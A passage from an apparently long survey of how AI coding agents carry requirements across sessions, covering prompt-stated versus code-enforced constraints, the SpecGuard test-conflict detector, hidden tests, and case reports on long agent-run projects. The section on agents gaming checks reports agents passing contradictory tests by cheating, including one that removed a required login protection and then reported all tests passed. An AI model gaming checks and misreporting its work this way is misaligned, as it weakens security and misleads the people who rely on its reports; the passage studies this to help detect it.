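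The model also judged its own contracts poorly. It missed 185 of the 481 that needed repair (38%) and flagged 211 of the 526 that did not (40%). GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score in the audit by Zhai and colleagues, but it is a stronger model, and it judged 24 packages that the researchers had selected and reviewed in advance.

### Requirements stated in a prompt and enforced in code

Programs that call language models contain another kind of contract, because they act on the model's reply and depend on it meeting certain requirements. The developer can state a requirement in the prompt, where it works like a note, or write code that checks it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a model. It covers the code around these calls, regardless of who wrote it, and not contracts that agents wrote for later sessions.

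The programs enforced 78% of the 5,017 constraints that Weng and colleagues found, but 67% of the constraints on the request were only instructions to the model. No checker could enforce some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully. But 268 of the unenforced constraints concerned form, which code can always check. For example, TradingAgents, a program for financial analysis, asks the model for at most eight indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a request to use a tool.

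The researchers judged the existing checks against a standard that did not come from the code. One agent described what each call had to achieve. A second agent wrote the expected contract from that description without seeing the code, and human reviewers checked the result. Although 82% of the calls had code checks both before and after them, only 5.3% met their whole contract, and the median call met a third of it. Many checks tested the format of a reply but not its content. An agent starting a new session therefore can't assume that a check it finds in the code covers the requirement.

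Weng and colleagues also compared enforcement with instructions. Code that enforced the missing constraint stopped the original attack for all 38 weaknesses they could trigger in practice, though some risk remained in 15 cases. For three of the weaknesses, they also tried labelling untrusted text in the prompt. This worked in one case and made no difference in another, and in the third the model had not misbehaved even without the label. Three cases are very few, but they fit the view that an enforced requirement is more dependable than a stated one.

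### How often agents game checks

Even a good check may not help the next session if an agent removes it, weakens it or writes code that passes it without doing the job. Researchers usually measure this by altering a test so that it contradicts the task description, which leaves no honest way to pass. They then see whether the agent reports the conflict or finds a way to pass anyway.

In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) used this method on SWE-bench problems and reported a cheating rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, an agent removed a login protection that the task had explicitly asked it to keep, because the altered test required its removal, and then reported that all tests passed.

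The 81% figure is not an estimate for ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. Even a much lower rate would matter over a long project, though, because a weakened test affects every later session. The figure also doesn't show how the agents interpreted the tests. Either the description or the test may be out of date, so following the test is a reasonable guess in some projects. Hiding the conflict from the user is harder to excuse, and it also keeps the next session from learning about it. Agents can follow their own faulty tests just as closely, as Qwen 3.8 Max did when it broke a correct email command in Multi-step SWE.

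### Protecting the checks

The simplest protection is to stop agents from editing the tests. In the refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas, agents reorganise code without changing what it does, and the grader rejects any solution that modifies a test file. An agent can still write code that produces the expected answers only for the tested inputs.

Hidden tests make that harder, because the agent doesn't know which inputs to expect. SWE Atlas also uses them. In one task, the agent had to write a function that runs a script once and returns the stored result if called again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the script again every time, and a hidden test exposed the mistake in all three attempts. The same tests missed much other unfinished work, such as old code the agent should have deleted. Every model would have passed 60% to 80% of these tasks on the tests alone, but scored roughly 15 to 40 percentage points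 lower when a language model also graded the code against a list of requirements.

Hidden tests are a particular problem for stateless agents because they enforce a requirement that the next session cannot see. A project that hides its tests therefore needs a visible statement of each requirement, such as a note, a contract or a smaller set of open tests.

SpecGuard, the tool that Biyani and Dvijotham built, looks for bad tests before the agent starts work. One model writes a formal specification from the task description and the code, without access to the tests, so that an error in the tests can't find its way into the specification. The same model, working separately, translates the tests. A further step matches the two, and Lean checks the proof of any contradiction. If *S*(*f*) means that a function *f* meets the specification and *T*(*f*) that it passes the tests, the tool tries to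 prove that

there is no *f* for which both *S*(*f*) and *T*(*f*) hold.

If a session changed the restaurant's test to expect 333, 333 and 333, the expected shares would sum to 999, but the description requires them to sum to 1,000. No function can satisfy both, so the tool could prove the test is wrong before another agent tries to pass it.

Biyani and Dvijotham compared SpecGuard with a simpler method that used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simpler method, the model read the task and the tests and gave its opinion five times, and the majority opinion decided the result. This method never declared a case inconclusive, so its detection rate is 100% minus its miss rate.

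| | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Wrongly reported no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard did not detect more conflicts than the judge with this model, although it reached 72.8% with Claude Fable 5. Its advantage is that it rarely approved a bad test. It also backed most of its findings with proofs, which covered 51.1% of the altered tasks. A project that held back every inconclusive task would stop about 92% of the bad tasks, but also about 24% of the good ones.

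As with CASCADE, a larger share of alarms would be false in practice, where bad cases are rarer than in the experiment. If one task in 100 had a contradictory test, about nine out of ten alarms would be false. Of 22 real conflicts from public projects, the tool found nine, missed one and was inconclusive about the other twelve.

A proof of a contradiction also depends on faithful translations. Biyani and Dvijotham read 60 of the formal versions behind successful proofs and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. The method assumes that the task description is correct and that nobody has tampered with it. In many projects the only description is a request, an issue report or a comment in ordinary language. The comment above `split_bill`, which no program checks, could then serve as the independent standard for detecting a corrupted test. This is a good reason to keep the prose next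 to the check, provided a session can't change both at once.

Someone still has to decide whether the specification matches what people want. In the study by Zhai and colleagues, an expert needed about an hour to review the 24 small packages, or two and a half minutes each. Repairing two of the specifications and their proofs took another half hour. Those programs were short and the reviewer knew the method well. Reviewing the contracts of a large project would take much longer, and each later change to a contract would need another review.

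## Case reports from long projects run by agents

An expert can review two dozen small specifications in an hour, but some teams have run agents for hundreds or thousands of sessions and produced far more code than anyone could read. Their reports describe which records the agents used to continue the work from one session to the next.

### A feature list in which everything starts as failing

An early design comes from Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025. A harness is the software around a model that starts its sessions, gives it tools and controls what text it receives. The first session in this design turns a request, such as one for a copy of the chat program Slack, into a set of project files, and writes none of the application. According to AI Engineer, the set consists of a feature list, a progress log, a Git repository and a script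 that sets up the project. For a copy of Anthropic's chat website, the feature list contained more than 200 features, all marked as failing, according to Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer*.

In each later session, the agent first reads the log and runs the script, which starts the application. Before adding anything, it can check whether the previous session left the application broken. The agent then works on one feature, tests it in a browser as a user would, commits the code and updates the log.

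For the restaurant, an entry in the feature list could look like this:

```json
{
  "feature": "The shares sum to the total",
  "steps": "Enter $10.00 for three people and add up the shares",
  "passes": false
}
```

When every feature is marked as failing at the start, an agent that forgets to update an entry only causes the next session to repeat a test. A log that lists only finished work doesn't show which features are missing, so an agent can mistake a half-built application for a complete one.

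The list is in JSON, a data format with named fields, because Anthropic's models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one. AI Engineer points out that the format doesn't prevent destructive edits. It also doesn't check anything about the application. A program that reads JSON will reject the entry above if a bracket is missing, but it will accept `true` in place of `false` whether or not anybody has added up the shares. The flag is therefore only a note, but it would become checkable if a test runner carried out the steps and set the flag itself.

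Even an agent that follows the steps carefully can miss a fault. The summary by ericfode in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* mentions that the browser tool could not easily detect pop-up alerts.

### Harness parts that outlive their purpose

In March 2026 Anthropic described a successor with three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the application, and an evaluator tests it. Before each round of work, the generator and the evaluator exchange files until they agree on what "done" will mean. Anthropic calls this agreement a sprint contract. One sprint contract had 27 criteria for the level editor of a game-making program.

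A language model, not a program, enforces these contracts. This evaluator clicks through the running application and judges each criterion. Early versions found real problems but judged them unimportant and approved the work. Anthropic revised the evaluator's prompt several times before its judgments were reasonable.

Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent on the same one-sentence request for a game maker. The single agent's game did not respond to the player. The harness produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. Each was run only once, and the harness's planner also expanded the request into 16 features, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the contracts.

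Newer models soon made some parts of these designs unnecessary. The earlier harness cleared the context between sessions partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context window filled. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, and the resets had become "dead weight". When Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into sprints and had the evaluator test the application once at the end.

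Each part of a harness depends on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone. No test fails when that assumption becomes false, so somebody has to remove the part and compare the results. Anthropic first removed many parts at once, which made the results worse and didn't show which parts had mattered. Removing them one at a time worked better.

Anthropic's later system, Managed Agents, makes fewer assumptions about what a model will need to remember. It keeps a complete log of events outside both the context window and the harness. After a crash, a new harness can continue from the last event. An agent can also reread any part of the log, whereas a summary discards details before anyone knows which ones later steps will need. But the log records events without identifying what must remain true, so a promise made on the first day is stored as just one of thousands of entries.

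### Sixteen agents and a compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) reports that 16 agents wrote one for the language C. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code that can compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. The project cost just under $20,000.

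Every session started in a fresh container with no context, and nobody assigned the work. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the project, and Git stopped a second agent from claiming the same one.

The test suite served largely as a to-do list. Hundreds of tests failed at first, and each agent could pick a different one. A session with no memory could learn from its test what was missing and when the repair was complete. The list also stayed current without anyone editing it. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and writes that the checker must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

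He also adapted the tests to their readers. They print only a few lines, because long output would fill the context window, and they put the reason for an error on the same line as the word ERROR, so that a simple text search finds it. Because agents would otherwise spend hours running tests, a fast option runs a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always gets the same sample, so it can recognise a new failure, but different agents get different samples. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 agents runs a given test is

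1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

with 10% samples, and only about 15% with 1% samples. The fast option therefore can't replace full runs.

Near the end of the project, agents frequently broke old features while adding new ones. Carlini responded with continuous integration, which runs tests on each new change, and stricter rules to block changes that broke existing code. This turned the old tests into durable commitments, but tests can only block bad changes, and the agents still had trouble writing good ones. When Carlini tried to fix the compiler's remaining faults, new features and repairs still frequently broke existing functions.

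Compiling Linux was harder to divide among agents because it amounted to one enormous test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini's solution was a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, the agent could narrow down the fault by compiling more of them with GCC. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files. Few projects have a trustworthy reference like GCC or test suites as thorough as those that already existed for C compilers.

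The project used notes too. Carlini instructed the agents to maintain progress files, and agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches, which no test could have recorded. He did not try the project without the notes or with weaker tests, so his report can't show how much each contributed.

### Theorems that other agents can build on

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof's 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform on which agents prove theorems together.

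As Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain, the platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, and nobody can edit a statement after publication. A proof may use other statements on the platform, including ones that nobody has proved yet. If a proof of a goal *G* uses the statements *L*₁ to *L*ₖ, Lean checks that

(*L*₁ and *L*₂ and … and *L*ₖ) ⇒ *G*.

Once other agents have proved all the *L*s, *G* is proved too, and nobody has to return to it. For the restaurant, *G* could be "the shares sum to the total", and the only *L* could be the division rule *T* = *nq* + *r*. One session could prove *G* from this rule today, and another could prove the rule next week without any information about restaurants.

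Neither session has to trust the other, for the same reason that the receiver of proof-carrying code doesn't have to trust its producer. Lean rejects a proof that leaves out a step, introduces a new axiom (an assumption accepted without proof) or doesn't exactly match the published statement. Because statements are fixed, no later session can quietly weaken a lemma that other proofs depend on, the way a session could loosen the assertion in `split_bill`.

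An agent can still publish a false statement. Lean will accept proofs that use it, but the goals that depend on those proofs will never be complete. This happened in a project on the Sensitivity Conjecture, a result about networks shaped like many-dimensional cubes. One agent based its proof on a lemma that another agent later disproved. The first agent then published a corrected version with the missing condition.

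During the Fermat project, agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that one agent had approved based on a general argument. Another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case. Such errors could waste the agents' time but could not make the final theorem incorrect.

The platform's label "Proved" also needed explaining, because Prove2Me checks each proof separately against the statements it uses. In principle, a proof of *A* could use *B* while a proof of *B* used *A*, and both would pass without either statement being established. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one agent therefore advised readers to call it "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning, and a day later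 built them as a single project that rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two outside checking tools then accepted the result.

### What the proofs left to prose

Agents on Prove2Me have to describe every statement in ordinary language and explain the idea behind every proof. Other agents search the statement descriptions for results they can reuse. The agents also share progress and lessons in a discussion channel.

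The Fermat agents also kept a shared plan, but its estimates were often far off. On the morning of the fifth day, the plan listed one to three weeks of work left on one major argument, and the agents finished it that evening. Lean can't check an estimate, and a wrong one can lead agents to work on the wrong part of a project.

The searchable descriptions also did not prevent duplication. Claude wrote in an assessment after the project that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated one from another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The agents had proved each theorem in isolation, which let them work without relying on each other but meant they often solved the same small problem again.

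People still have to judge whether a formal statement means what it should. Chen and colleagues cite an audit by other researchers in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. On Prove2Me, a person has to confirm each of a project's main milestones and definitions, as well as its goal. An agent that has not seen the source translates the Lean back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the source. Nobody has to review the thousands of smaller lemmas, because they matter only if they help to prove a reviewed statement. In the Fermat project, people wrote only the one-line goal, and the final build also derived Mathlib's standard version of the theorem from it.

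Anthropic removed the agents' comments from the published proof because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. The resulting proof is certain but very hard to learn from. It also takes a lot of work to maintain. Moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. Checked records can evidently break even when the facts they state haven't changed, but the checker reports which ones have broken.

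Proofs written in prose can also have hidden gaps. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of mathematical symmetry, is 15,000 pages long, according to Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem*. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but it had a gap in one case, the quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of about 1,200 pages.

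### A frozen document in place of tests

Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, describes a project with a very different kind of record. The software was a coding agent with about 718,000 lines of code. The part that handled the model's answers as they arrived assumed that a panel on the screen stayed open until the answer was complete, so closing it early lost the answer. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to reopen the panel and find the complete text with nothing repeated, but no test checked for this.

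An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a specification in prose. In 14 further sessions, it compared the specification with the existing code and made about 85 corrections. The number of files that needed to change rose from 110 to 160. Abenhaïm then froze the specification. The agent wrote the code and, in 17 more sessions, compared it with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections. The process ended when the agent found nothing to correct in two sessions in a row.

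The change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430. Nobody reviewed the code or ran the program until the end. It then worked the first time, the project's older tests still passed, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs in about 30 later uses.

The text was frozen, so, as with a published theorem statement, the agent couldn't make faulty code look correct by changing the requirement. But a language model, not a checker, compared the code with the text, and its results were erratic. It found only two faults in the fifth session, but 62 more in the next ten, including ten in the fifteenth. It found none in the following two.

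Two clean sessions are therefore weak evidence that no faults remained. If a session has a chance *d* of noticing a particular fault, the fault survives two sessions with probability

(1 − *d*)².

With *d* at 50%, this is 25%. The real figure could be higher, because the same model did all the checking and may have missed the same fault each time. Lean, by contrast, will reject an invalid step every time.

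The behaviour had no test at the start, although the agent wrote tests during the project under a standing instruction. A test of this behaviour could send numbered pieces of text, close and reopen the panel halfway through, and check that every number appears exactly once. Tests like this would be more useful to later sessions than the 55-page specification, because a session that changes one line could run them in seconds instead of repeating the comparison. The specification would still help explain the design.

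Abenhaïm acknowledges that this is a single case without a comparison, that outsiders can't repeat it because the code is private, and that he designed the tool he was testing.

### Successes without a comparison group

In November, Martin (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me, although the failed attempts at the theorem suggest that agents needed it to keep track of such a large project. The 1,000 agents used Git, a grading program and a shared database in which they claimed tasks and left notes. The new proof was one seventh as long as the original and took a third as many output tokens.

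This doesn't show that notes in a database can replace Prove2Me. The agents ran a newer model and started with 60 fixed statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first project. The grader still checked every proof. The agents did without the platform's way of organising the work, but too much else had changed to show whether it had ever been essential.

Chen and colleagues report that six agents on Prove2Me turned a textbook into 151,000 lines of Lean. An earlier project elsewhere used 30,000 agents to produce 130,000 lines. The projects used different books and models, and Chen and colleagues write that they can't separate the effect of better models from that of the platform with their data.

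None of these projects had a second team with the same model, task and budget but a different kind of record. Without that comparison, a report can show that a combination of tests, notes and tools was sufficient, but not which parts were necessary. Without the progress files, Carlini's compiler might have turned out just as well or much worse. Teams are also less likely to write about projects that collapsed, so nobody knows how often the same methods fail. Most of these reports come from people who built the model or tool they describe.

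The choice of projects also matters, because compilers and mathematical proofs have unusually precise definitions of success. GCC and Lean can't check whether a restaurant has made its receipts less confusing.

### How much agents' experiments add to code and tests

Agents on ordinary projects often learn by running a short program and reading the output. In an example from *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026), an agent created a Telegram channel, looked at the format of the reply and wrote code to extract the channel's number from it. The code preserved what the agent had learned, and it would probably fail if Telegram changed the format.

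Monperrus measured how common this is in the logs of 29,260 runs of his own coding agents from February to October 2026. About a quarter of the lines of code were in throwaway programs that the agents ran once and never saved. To trace what survived, he looked for distinctive numbers and names that first appeared in the output of a program and later in saved code. At least one turned up in 11.6% of 24,957 edits. When he matched each session with output from an unrelated project, the figure was 0.12%, so chance explains very little of the result.

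These edits were longer than average and contained 27.9% of the edited lines. Monperrus calls this a minimum, because an agent can learn from an experiment without copying anything from its output. But all of an edit's lines are counted if it contains a single copied number, even lines unrelated to the experiment. The study also measures only how much of the saved code came from experiments. The agents may have discovered far more that they never wrote down.

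Such values were twice as common in edits to tests (19.1%) as in edits to other code (9.5%). The difference matters for later sessions because a saved number, such as a tax rate, stays in the program after it becomes wrong, and only a test that fetches the current rate will fail. A saved value, like the flag in Anthropic's feature list, can be wrong even when a program can read it, though Monperrus counts structured data such as JSON as checkable knowledge because programs can read it.

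Monperrus tried to repeat 400 old experiments to find out how long this kind of knowledge lasts. Most could not run properly or gave no useful answer in the isolated environment he used. Of the 109 that gave a useful answer, 78 (71.6%) gave the same answer as before. The others had changed because of software upgrades, new data or edits to the code. The share that still held did not fall steadily with age, so a note's date would have been a poor guide to whether it was still true.

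Monperrus found 41 repositories that agents had written entirely, and 33 of them had no test suite, although his standing instructions asked for tests. Five of the other eight had tests that ran. These five suites contained only 3 to 15 tests each, and all of them passed, up to seven weeks after the last change. In the 33 repositories without tests, a later session has to use the saved knowledge to find out whether it still holds.
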